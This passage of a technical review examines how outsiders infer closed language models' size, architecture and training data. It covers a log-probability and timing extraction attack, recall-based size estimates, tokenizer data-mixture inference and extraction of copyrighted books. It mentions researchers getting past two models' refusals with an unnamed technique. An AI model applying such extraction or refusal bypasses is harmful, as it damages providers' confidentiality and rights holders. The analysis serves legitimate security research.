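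Guessing the same depth for every model would beat the timing stage on this collection. Of the 19 test models above 3 billion parameters, 18 have between 28 and 48 layers. Always guessing 32 layers, the most common depth, would give an average error of about 17%. That guess might be useless for a much larger commercial model, but the group would need test models with a wider range of depths to show that timing does better.

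### What the attack costs

Measuring the width uses almost all of the tokens. It requires a million answers to each of 20,000 prompts, or 20 billion requests. At about 40 tokens per request, including a short system prompt, the total is 800 billion tokens. The timing stage uses only about 10 million, and using more barely improves its accuracy.

Ellis and colleagues estimate that the attack needs roughly 100 billion to 1 trillion tokens per model, with a median of about 400 billion. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, the median attack would cost $400,000. At the GPT-4.1 prices used by Chauvin and colleagues, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, it would cost about $1.3 million.

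The group calculate that NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as an older attack that uses a logit bias. For OLMo-3 7B, the ratio is about 33. The older attack would need about 14 billion tokens, or $14,000 at the illustrative price, and NightVision about 450 billion, or $450,000.

This comparison unfairly favors NightVision. It includes only the 23 cases in which the error in width fell to 30% or less, whereas the logit-bias attack usually finds the width almost exactly. It also assumes that the logit-bias attack measures every token in the vocabulary, but finding the width alone doesn't require that.

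Request limits could be as serious an obstacle as the price. The median attack needs about 10 billion requests, which would take 116 days at 1,000 requests per second. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI had begun to require at least 16 output tokens per request for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At the GPT-4.1 prices above, this minimum would more than double the cost of the median attack.

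### What changes on a commercial service

Ellis and colleagues ran each model on a single graphics processor and, for the timing tests, sent one request at a time. They repeated each measurement 100 times and discarded the extreme values. A commercial provider runs many customers' requests together in batches, and a request may have to wait before processing begins. *Mirage* (2026) describes the time to the first token as mostly this waiting time plus prefill. Repeating a measurement reduces the effect of random delays, but it cannot remove a delay that grows with prompt length, as waiting time might if the service schedules long prompts differently.

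Caching could also interfere with NightVision's timing measurements. Many services store the work they have done on a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins with the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) detected caching at 8 of 17 providers in September and October 2024. NightVision's timing prompts repeat a fixed passage, so a long prompt begins with the same text as a shorter one. A service with a cache could skip most of the work, and the time would no longer grow with the square of the prompt's length. An attacker could avoid this by using random text, as Gu and colleagues did for measurements they wanted to keep out of the cache.

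The attacker also doesn't know the hardware, and so doesn't know c. Ellis and colleagues try to solve this by timing a set of models on each platform and treating the ratio of the platforms' average slopes as the difference in speed. When they transferred estimates between two types of Nvidia processor, the average error was again about 50%.

This correction works only if the two sets of models have a similar average depth. If every model on the commercial service were twice as deep as the reference models, the correction would remove the extra time as if slower hardware had caused it, halving every depth estimate. With only one model on the commercial service, it would return roughly the average depth of the reference models, whatever the target's real depth.

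An unfamiliar architecture can also mislead the attacker. Qwen 3.5 models use ordinary attention in only some of their layers, and the computation in the other layers grows in proportion to the prompt's length. If only one layer in four of a 48-layer model used ordinary attention, the timing formula would give an estimate of about 12 layers. Ellis and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 needed its own value of c, and they suggest that an attacker first identify the model's family.

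Noise in the log-probabilities is a separate problem for the width measurement. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt repeatedly for two weeks and found that the log-probabilities fluctuated. The values can change slightly depending on the processor and the other requests in the same batch. NightVision has to distinguish small eigenvalues from noise, so these fluctuations would make the bend harder to find. The attacker can reduce the noise by averaging the values for tokens that appear often, but a rare token may appear only once or twice.

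The model might also change during a long attack. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. None of these was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. If a provider changed the last matrix halfway through an attack, the table would contain answers from two models, and its rank could be higher than the width of either.

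### Timing results from live services

Researchers have used timing to infer whether a commercial model is decoder-only, a much simpler property than depth. In a decoder-only transformer, each token draws only on earlier tokens, so a service can reuse its work on the beginning of a prompt when the ending changes. In transformers where each token draws on the whole text, a new ending changes the calculations for every token, so the service can't reuse that work.

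Gu and colleagues tested OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which converts a text into a list of numbers. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, then new prompts that shared the first 95% of those letters. The service responded significantly faster to these than to entirely new prompts. The returned numbers changed with the ending, so the service was not simply repeating a stored answer. If the model is a transformer, it must therefore be decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The test needs no reference models or knowledge of the hardware, because it compares two sets of response times from the same service.

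Timing can also measure a closed model's speed. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of Inception Labs' Mercury 2 that treated response time as the sum of a fixed delay, a set time for each prompt token and a set time for each output token. The test subtracted cached tokens from the prompt length, which NightVision's attacker could also do on services that report the number of cached tokens. The test did not try to infer Mercury 2's depth or width.

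### Later work

A limited search found no published reply to NightVision or improved version of it. The closest later work, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026), describes an attack that needs a logit bias but no log-probabilities. The attack works because computers store larger numbers with coarser spacing, so whether a tiny bias survives rounding depends on the size of the logit it is added to. An attacker who knows the approximate range of two logits can recover both exactly in at most 52 queries by choosing biases near a point where the spacing changes. The recovered values include the shared constant, which cannot be recovered from log-probabilities.

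Chen and Gong used the method to recover the last matrix of a small model with a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 64, up to an unknown transformation. The basic attack assumes that the same prompt always produces exactly the same logits. The fluctuations in GPT-4.1's log-probabilities suggest that this is often untrue of live services. A provider can also block the attack by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

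## Estimating a model's size from what it remembers

Two methods from 2026 estimate a language model's parameter count from its output text alone, without the log-probabilities and response times that NightVision needs. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tests how many obscure facts a model knows. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well it continues passages from famous texts. Both calibrate their scores on open models, and the scores rise with size. But the scores also depend on how the developer trained the model, and Li's estimates for closed models depend heavily on the scoring rules. Li put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters in April and 4.7 trillion in July.

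### Why recall limits size

A model can work out the answers to some questions, but it has to store others in its weights, such as the year a particular small museum opened. Li counts a founding year as about nine bits of information, because there are roughly 500 plausible years and 2⁹ is 512.

Li cites one experiment that found a transformer can store about 2 bits per parameter and another that found 3.6. A model that knew a billion unrelated founding years would need at least 4.5 billion parameters at 2 bits each, or 2.5 billion at 3.6.

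An outsider can ask only a small sample of questions, so the storage limit is of little help in estimating a model's size. Li's test has 1,400 questions. At nine bits each, the answers come to 12,600 bits, which would fit into 6,300 parameters. The estimates of billions or trillions of parameters come from comparing the model's score with those of open models. This assumes that the closed model's developer stored similar facts in its weights about as efficiently as other developers did. If the developer was more efficient, the estimate will be too high, so even a figure described as a lower bound can exceed the true size.

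### Obscure questions in seven tiers

Li took 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 401 from GPT-5. Another 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. The remaining 97 are mostly handwritten.

Six landmark models of different sizes define the first six of seven difficulty tiers, each with 200 questions. A question belongs to a landmark's tier if that model answers it correctly and the next smaller landmark does not. The seventh tier contains questions that no landmark answered correctly.

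| Tier | Landmark model | Example of what a question asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | The year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | The field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion parameters) | The founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | The field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt |
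| 7 | None | The country that contains Tadekho Hill |

Another language model marks the answers, and the overall score A is the average of the seven tier scores. For the July version, Li fitted a line to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

Here N is the parameter count in billions, so a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points to the score. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives

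log₁₀(N) = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67

and N is therefore about 4,700 billion. A difference of one point in the score would change this estimate by about 16%.

The line accounts for 91% of the variation in the open models' scores (R² = 0.910). This figure overstates the line's precision, because the largest model is about 12,000 times the size of the smallest, and a line can fit well over such a wide range while missing individual models by a lot. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% prediction band extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which gives a range of about 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

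The way Li chose the questions also helps the fit. Li assigned a question to a tier because a larger landmark answered it and a smaller one did not, and discarded about 15% of candidates for breaking this pattern. Five of the landmarks are also among the 93 reference models. Leaving a landmark out of the calculation still gives a good fit, but the questions it helped select remain.

For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count explains 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for the count of parameters active for each token. This suggests that experts store facts even when a token does not use them. If so, measuring recall could reveal parameters that barely affect response time. The practical advantage of using the total count is smaller than these percentages suggest. Sturgeon and Chan (2026) point out in *Sanity-Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that in the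 April version, the median error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

### How scoring and refusals change the estimates

In April, Li scored each correct answer as 1, each wrong answer as −1 and each refusal as 0. According to the paper, negative tier scores counted in full, but Sturgeon and Chan found that the code had replaced them with zero. For example, if a small model got 20 of a tier's 200 questions right and 120 wrong, and refused the other 60, its score for the tier should be −50%, but the code would record 0%.

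Small models guess wrongly more often, so this floor raises their scores the most and flattens the line. In Li's later recalculation, with a penalty of one point, a tenfold increase in size adds 29.5 points to the score without the floor but only 16.5 with it. A model that scores five points higher than another is therefore estimated to be about 1.5 times as large without the floor and about twice as large with it.

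Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. These included a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, many of whom share a name with another researcher. Removing the flagged questions and the floor reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% band from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They warn against treating 1.5 trillion as the true size and see the change as evidence that the method is unreliable.

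Li replied that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". Li also listed results for different scoring rules and sets of reference models, in which the estimates for GPT-5.5 range from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

The July version drops the penalty, so a wrong answer and a refusal both score zero and the floor makes no difference. Its abstract and main table still contain results from April, but its appendices give the new estimates. The table shows sizes in trillions of parameters.

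| Model | Li, April | Sturgeon and Chan, corrected | Li, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.2 | – | 3.0 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was estimated to be nearly twice the size of GPT-4.1 in April, but only a quarter of its size in July. Removing the penalty for wrong answers raises the estimates for models that guess, such as GPT-4.1, relative to those for models that refuse when unsure. The open models can't be used to determine which rule is better, because the line fits them about equally well whatever the penalty, with R² between 0.91 and 0.94 with the floor in place.

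Refusals alone can produce a large difference in estimated size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and refused 15% of the tier-5 questions. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1% and refused 85% of them. The July formula converts these scores to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Li argues that estimates for models that refuse often are lower bounds, since a model may refuse questions it could answer correctly. Sonnet 4 plausibly retained most of its predecessor's knowledge, but the test cannot confirm this.

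The estimates for the largest models have a further weakness. Only three reference models have about a trillion parameters or more. In April, the largest of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 1% on tier 6, while GPT-5.5 with thinking enabled scored 43%. GPT-5.5's tier 6 answers added about 6 points to its overall score, which multiplied its estimated size by about 2.6. But no reference model could show how many parameters it takes to answer such questions.

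### Next-word accuracy on famous texts

Nikolić gives the model a few words from a famous text and asks for the next word, rather than asking for facts. The 37 texts include *Hamlet*, the Bible, *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, which almost any large collection of training text should contain, often many times. Nikolić uses them to measure how much a model can hold, whereas other researchers use memorised text to find out what was in the training data.

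For each text, Nikolić takes 100 random passages at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens, and puts each one to the model in five differently worded prompts. The model gets credit if any of its five answers is right. Four obscure recent works serve as a baseline, so the total is

100 × 6 × 5 × (37 + 4) = 123,000 prompts

For each famous text and length, Nikolić records both the model's accuracy and that accuracy minus the model's average accuracy on the baseline texts. The subtraction is meant to remove general skill at predicting words. This gives 444 numbers per model. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of these numbers that varies most from model to model, and z is the value of that sum for a given model.

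Nikolić fitted a curve to 19 dense open models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters:

size in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

A model with z = 2 would have an estimated size of 41.18 × e^1.24, or about 142 billion parameters. Nikolić halves this to get a lower bound of 71 billion.

The halving comes from a test in which Nikolić left out each of the 19 models in turn and repeated the whole calculation. Every predicted size was between half and twice the true one. This is a good result, but 19 successes do not guarantee the next model will fall within the same range. Some of the models are also closely related. For example, the only two models with 405 billion parameters are successive versions of Hermes from the same developer, so when one was left out, the calculation could still use the other to place a model of that size.

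A second method compares two models directly. For each text, Nikolić averages the difference in their accuracy over the six lengths. If neither model has a real advantage, each text is equally likely to favour either one. Nikolić therefore reverses the signs of these differences in many combinations and checks how often the total is as large as the one observed. If this happens less than 5% of the time, Nikolić concludes that the more accurate model is larger.

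Among the 19 dense models, about 9% of these conclusions were wrong. The 5% threshold protects against differences due to chance, but not against cases where a smaller model really remembers the texts better.

For a model of unknown size, Nikolić finds the largest dense model that it beats in this comparison. The final bound is that model's size or half the estimate from the curve, whichever is higher. Because the method takes the highest result from many comparisons, a single mistake can make the bound too high.

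### Bounds for mixture-of-experts and closed models

Nikolić tested the method on 16 open mixture-of-experts models. The bounds ranged from 11% of the listed size for MiMo-V2-Pro (111 billion of 1 trillion parameters) to 86% for WizardLM-2 8x22B (151 billion of 176 billion). Nikolić reports that none of the bounds exceeded the true size.

The WizardLM result is doubtful, however. The listed size of 176 billion is 8 × 22 billion, but the experts in such a model share some layers. Mixtral 8x22B, which WizardLM-2 was built on, is usually listed at about 141 billion parameters. If that is also WizardLM's size, the bound of 151 billion is too high.

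Before halving, the estimate for the same model, WizardLM, was 302 billion parameters, well above even the listed 176 billion. This also contradicts Nikolić's argument that the curve cannot overestimate a mixture-of-experts model's total size, because each prediction uses only some of its parameters.

For closed models, Nikolić reports only lower bounds, including 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 217 billion for GPT-5.3 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. The models could be much larger. MiMo-V2-Pro has the same 111-billion bound as GPT-5.4 but is nine times that size.

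The low, repeated bounds for OpenAI's models do not support Nikolić's inference that the company has stopped increasing their size. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a bound of 111 billion parameters because each beat Command A, a dense model of that size, and none beat a larger one. They could still differ greatly in size. The direct comparison also cannot give any model a bound above 405 billion, because no larger dense model was available.

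### Does size outweigh the training recipe?

Nikolić's method assumes that size affects recall of famous texts more than any other difference between models does. The value z measures whatever makes the models' scores differ most. As Nikolić acknowledges, if the models had differed mainly in how long they were trained, z would have measured that instead.

The accurate predictions for dense models support the assumption, as does one of Li's results. Among 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026, newer models scored no higher on factual knowledge than older ones of the same size. Scores changed by −0.1 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.31 to +0.08). An earlier study of general capabilities estimated that the size needed for a given level of performance halves every three and a half months. If this also applied to facts, Li's scores would have risen by about 1.2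 points a month. Sturgeon and Chan repeated the analysis in several ways and reached the same conclusion.

This suggests that general progress in training has not made models store facts much more efficiently. But it describes an average, and models of the same size can differ greatly. Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro both have about a trillion parameters, but Nikolić's curve gives 667 billion for one and 198 billion for the other before halving. Li's April line put two Llama models with 70 billion parameters at roughly 250 to 290 billion, and Nemotron-70B, Nvidia's fine-tuned version of a Llama model of that size, at about 490 billion. Fine-tuning does not add parameters, so some of this difference probably comes from how readily each model answers.

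Several parts of the training recipe could change recall:

- **Repetition.** An earlier study cited by Li found that the number of facts a model can store depends on the number of passes through the data as well as on its size.
- **Choice of data.** Li compared the share of models that knew a fact with how often people viewed the relevant Wikipedia page. For the 78 questions with this information, the correlation was 0.77. Page views are a rough guide to how often a subject appears in online text, so a developer who filtered out such text, or repeated it, would probably change the score.
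- **Removal of memorised text.** Nikolić notes that a developer who trained a model to forget famous books, perhaps over copyright concerns, would make it look smaller.
- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which might give it a different mix of facts from ordinary web text. A reader of Sturgeon and Chan's post suggested checking whether this makes the small model look larger than it is.

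Nikolić ranked the famous texts by each model's accuracy to check whether the models had seen them equally often. The rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.91 between pairs of models. But if one model scored 50%, 40% and 30% on three texts, and another that saw each text more often scored 70%, 60% and 50%, their rankings would be identical. The check can therefore show that models recall the same texts best, but it cannot detect that one developer repeated all of them more often, which is the difference most easily mistaken for size.

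When a model's size is known, how much it remembers offers a little information about its training. A model that remembers much more or less than others of its size must differ from them in some other way, but its score alone can't show whether the cause was repetition, filtering, fine-tuning or the architecture.

### The two methods on the same models

The table shows sizes in billions of parameters. For closed models, there is no true size to compare with.

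| Model | True size | Nikolić, lower bound | Nikolić, before halving | Li, April | Sturgeon and Chan, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | about 1,000 | 405 | 667 | 3,121 | 680 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 104 | 90 | 113 | 145 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 35 | 37 | 18 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 433 | 866 | 5,300 | 1,399 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 405 | 563 | 1,730 | 661 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | 35 | 51 | 158 | – |
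| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 49 | 99 | 65 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 111 | 163 | 1,000 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 111 | 122 | 2,200 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 104 | 144 | 207 | – |

Sturgeon and Chan's corrections bring the two methods' estimates much closer together for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But agreement between the methods is weak evidence that an estimate is right, because both measure recall and can be wrong in the same way. For Llama 4 Scout, both give about a third of the true size or less.

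Nikolić's and Li's estimates also rank models differently. Before halving, Nikolić's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 is 572 billion parameters, almost five times the figure for GPT-4.1. Li's July formula puts Sonnet 4 at less than one-fortieth the size of GPT-4.1. Refusals probably explain much of this difference. Nikolić asks for the next word of a passage, which gives a model less reason to refuse, and one of the five prompts tells it to guess if unsure. Refusals may also help explain why Li's April estimate fell by more than half from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Haiku 4.5, while Nikolić's bound rose.

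Nikolić and Li also differ in how they treat models that think before answering. Nikolić tested only models whose thinking could be switched off, which excluded Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o-series. In April, Li reported the higher score when a model had been tested both with and without thinking. In the July results, thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 62.1% to 70.2%. By Li's formula, this increases its estimated size from about 240 billion to 780 billion parameters, although thinking does not change a model's weights.

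Both tests are cheap to run. Nikolić's test uses a few million input tokens and usually less than a million output tokens per model, whereas NightVision needs hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Shared mistakes as evidence of shared weights

Li also uses the questions to test whether a provider built a new model from an old one. Two separately trained models may answer the same obscure questions correctly, but they should rarely produce the same wrong answer. Li therefore calculates how often the two models' answers match on the tier 5 and 6 questions that both got wrong.

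When GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, which suggests that they share weights. The median for models from different companies was zero. Successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 matched less than 10% of the time, and Li infers from this that OpenAI retrained the model each time. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 matched on 89% of their shared errors, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update made after pretraining. However, the Claude comparison used only nine questions, and the comparisons between successive GPT-5 versions used 11 to 48.

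The test also finds links between different companies' models that are hard to interpret. GPT-5 and Grok-4 gave the same wrong answer to 38% of the 21 questions they both got wrong. The rate was at least 30% between Llama 3.1 70B and several other companies' models, including Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Li suggests that developers may have trained on Llama's output. Faulty questions could also contribute. If two models both describe the better-known of two researchers with the same name, the test counts this as a shared mistake even if the models were trained separately.

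## Inferring pretraining data from tokenizers and memorised text

Outsiders have two main ways to learn what text a developer used for pretraining. The first is to study the tokenizer, which many companies publish even when they keep the model closed. Its contents depend on which letter combinations were common in the text the developer built it from, so an outsider can estimate how much of that text was French or computer code, for example, but can't identify specific documents. The second is to look for text the model has memorised. If a model reproduces long passages of a book almost word for word, those passages were almost certainly in its training data, but this doesn't show what proportion of the data was of each kind.

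### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE), a method from data compression. A program splits sample text into words and each word into bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs, merges the most common pair into a new token, and repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

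In the text "the then the hen", with each letter as one unit, the pair h+e occurs four times, t+h three times and e+n twice, so the program first creates the token "he". Now t+he occurs three times and he+n twice, so the second merge creates "the". The program saves the merges in order because the tokenizer applies them in the same order to new text.

Each entry in a tokenizer's merge list records the most common pair of tokens at that point in the tokenizer's training. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair is common in code and rare in ordinary prose, so the tokenizer's training text must have contained a lot of code.

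### From merges to data shares

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, found a way to calculate the proportions from the whole list. The attacker chooses some categories of text, collects a sample of each and counts the pairs. Suppose the categories are English and French, with these counts per 1,000 characters:

| Pair | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 2 |
| es | 10 | 25 |
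| er | 20 | 8 |

If a is the English share of the text, the pairs occur at these rates in the mixture:

- th: 30a + 2(1 − a) = 2 + 28a
- es: 10a + 25(1 − a) = 25 − 15a
- er: 20a + 8(1 − a) = 8 + 12a

If "th" comes before "es" in the merge list, then 2 + 28a must be at least 25 − 15a, so a is at least 23/43, or about 0.53. If "es" then comes before "er", 25 − 15a must be at least 8 + 12a, so a is at most 17/27, or about 0.63. These two merges put the English share between 53% and 63%, and thousands more can narrow the range much further.

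With more categories, let αᵢ be the share of category i and cᵢ(p) the rate of pair p in it. If the program chose pair m at some step, then for every other pair p

Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

The example keeps the counts fixed for simplicity. In the real method, the attacker applies each merge to the samples and recounts before writing the next set of inequalities.

Because the attacker's samples are not the developer's text, two pairs with similar rates may appear in the wrong order and make the inequalities contradict each other. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow some violation of each inequality and choose the shares that minimise the total violation. This is a standard optimisation problem called a linear program. Writing out every inequality would take too much memory, so their software starts with a few, solves the problem, adds any inequalities that the answer violates and solves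 it again. The attack can take up to a day on a commercial tokenizer, but it requires no queries to the model.

### Accuracy on known mixtures

To test the method, Hayase and colleagues built 100 tokenizers for each type of mixture, each from 10 gigabytes of text in known proportions. They compared the method with two simpler ones, which measure how compactly the tokenizer encodes each category or count how many tokens in the vocabulary seem to belong to each. The table converts their results for mixtures of five categories into a typical error in percentage points.

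| Categories | Guessing | Better of the two simpler methods | Merge-list method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural languages | 20 | 9 | 0.02 |
| Programming languages | 20 | 5 | 0.06 |
| English sources (web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers) and code | 20 | 14 | 1.3 |

The method is extremely accurate for languages, which have very different letter combinations. It is less accurate for sources such as books and websites, because they share most of their vocabulary.

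These tests favoured the attacker, whose samples came from the same collections as the tokenizer's text. With tokenizers built from web pages in ten languages and pair counts taken from Wikipedia, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points, which is still accurate enough to tell a mainly English tokenizer from a multilingual one. Leaving out up to 50 of 112 languages also made the estimates worse, though they remained much better than guessing.

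The type of tokenizer matters too. Some tokenizers start from characters instead of bytes, including those of the first LLaMA models, Mistral and Google's Gemma. For these, the typical error on ten languages was about 0.9 points even with matching samples. Hayase and colleagues suggest that languages with many different characters have fewer very common pairs, so these languages are underrepresented among the early merges.

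### Shares inferred for commercial tokenizers

The researchers then applied the method to published tokenizers, using 116 categories: 111 languages other than English, four English sources and code. The table shows the largest groups as percentages of the text.

| Tokenizer | Code | Languages other than English | English web | English books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 83.6 | 15.4 |
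| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 3.2 | 27.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 39.0 | 20.7 | 7.4 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5 | 3.7 | 12.7 | 17.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 18.3 | 46.6 | 17.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3 (added merges only) | 30.2 | 48.5 | 12.7 | 8.5 |

Some of these results agree with what the developers had disclosed. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training data to keep only English, and the method estimates that 99.1% of it is English. OpenAI also said GPT-4o was more multilingual than its predecessors. The method estimates that 39% of GPT-4o's text is not in English and finds 68 languages that each make up at least 0.1% of the text.

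Other results were new. Nothing public had suggested that code made up more than half of the text used to train Claude's first tokenizer. The estimate that books made up 15.4% of the text for GPT-2's tokenizer was also a surprise, because OpenAI described its data as web pages linked from Reddit. OpenAI had reported finding some books in that data, but the estimate suggests many more. This estimate warrants caution because the method is weakest at separating books from web text.

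These figures also depend on which categories the attacker chooses. The method has no category for chat logs, subtitles or text written by other models, so it assigns their letter patterns to the categories it does have.

### When the tokenizer's data differ from the model's

The percentages apply to the text used to build the tokenizer, which can differ from the text used to train the model. The difference may be large for Llama 3. Meta added 27,744 merges to GPT-3.5's list of 100,000, so Hayase and colleagues analysed only the additions. They estimate that 48.5% of the text used to learn these merges was in languages other than English. Meta said only that more than 5% of Llama 3's pretraining data was high-quality text in other languages. Both figures can be right if Meta added the merges mainly to improve how the tokenizer handles other languages.

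Meta reported that about 82% of the pretraining data for the first LLaMA models came from web crawls and 4.5% from books. For the tokenizer's training data, the merge-list method estimates 11.3% web and 23.1% books. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture with more books, whose vocabulary is more standard. Part of the difference could also be error, because the method has difficulty with character-based tokenizers like this one and with comparisons involving English sources. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) lists LLaMA's pretraining data as the source of its tokenizer. That could also be true, since a developer can draw on the same collection in different proportions for the tokenizer and the model.

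Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-4 has the same tokenizer as GPT-3.5, so the method gives an estimate of 62.6% code for both, even if their training data differed. A tokenizer is better evidence of what its developer planned for when building it than of what any particular model was trained on.

### Access to the merge list

An attacker needs the tokenizer's merge list, which the model's answers do not contain. Companies often publish it because they charge by the token and customers want to check the count, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* explains. Anthropic stopped publishing its list with Claude 3, so the Claude figures apply only to the first two generations.

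A company could publish the vocabulary without the merge list. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can run without the list, and that a vocabulary alone is harder to attack because it doesn't record the merge order. But tokenizers usually number their tokens in the order they were created, and Hayase and colleagues point out that anyone can rebuild the merges from a vocabulary numbered this way, so the company would also have to renumber the tokens. Shuffling the merges is riskier because the tokenizer would split many words in ways the model had never seen.

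A limited search found no published method for recovering a closed tokenizer through an API. In principle, token counts would reveal part of it, because a short string that a service counts as one token is in the vocabulary. Counts can also reveal some of the merge order. Suppose a vocabulary contains "ab", "bc" and "cd" but no longer combinations of these letters. If the tokenizer merges b and c first, "abcd" becomes three tokens (a, bc, d), and otherwise it becomes two (ab, cd). But this only compares merges that compete for the same letters, whereas calculating data shares uses the position of every merge in a single list.

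### Rare tokens as traces of particular sources

A tokenizer can also help show whether its developer used a particular collection of text. This is a form of membership inference, the attempt to find out whether a given item was in the training data. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests this on websites from C4, a public collection of web text. The best evidence comes from rare tokens, and the order of the merges adds little. If a website repeatedly uses an unusual product name, and the tokenizer has a token for that name, the website was probably in the tokenizer's training text.

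The attack is more accurate overall than the strongest earlier method and needs fewer reference tokenizers. Its advantage is less consistent when the attacker can tolerate only a few false alarms.

Shuffling the merge order therefore does little to prevent this attack. Removing rare tokens weakens it, but the tokenizer then splits the affected words into unusually many pieces, which an attacker can also detect.

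*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) tries to estimate how common each token was in the hidden text, a more detailed target than the shares of broad categories.

### Books recovered from four commercial models

Memorised text is more direct evidence about the model itself because it comes from the model's own answers. Nikolić used a model's recall of famous texts to estimate its size. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested which books they could recover from four commercial models, and how much of each.

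The researchers ran the experiments in August and September 2025 on 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. They chose most of the books because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised them. For each book, they gave the model being tested a short piece of the opening and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a known technique to get around the refusals. If the continuation roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more until the model refused or ended the book, or until they reached their limit on requests. They supplied no further text from the book.

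To measure recall, the group matched the output to the book and joined matching passages separated by only a few non-matching words. They discarded any passage with fewer than 100 matching words, then divided the number of remaining matched words by the number of words in the book. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which has about 80,000 words.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Requests to continue | Cost of these requests |
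|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most of the experiments, though, recovered 10% of the book or less. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which was about 3,700 words.

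The group warn against using the figures to rank the models, because they used different settings for each and mostly report the single run that recovered the most text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing only the two settings that discourage repetition greatly changed how much of *Harry Potter* they recovered.

A model may have memorised more of the book than a low score suggests. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but the same request sometimes succeeded later. The group also note that starting from other chapters can reveal more memorised text.

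### Why a long match shows that the text was in the data

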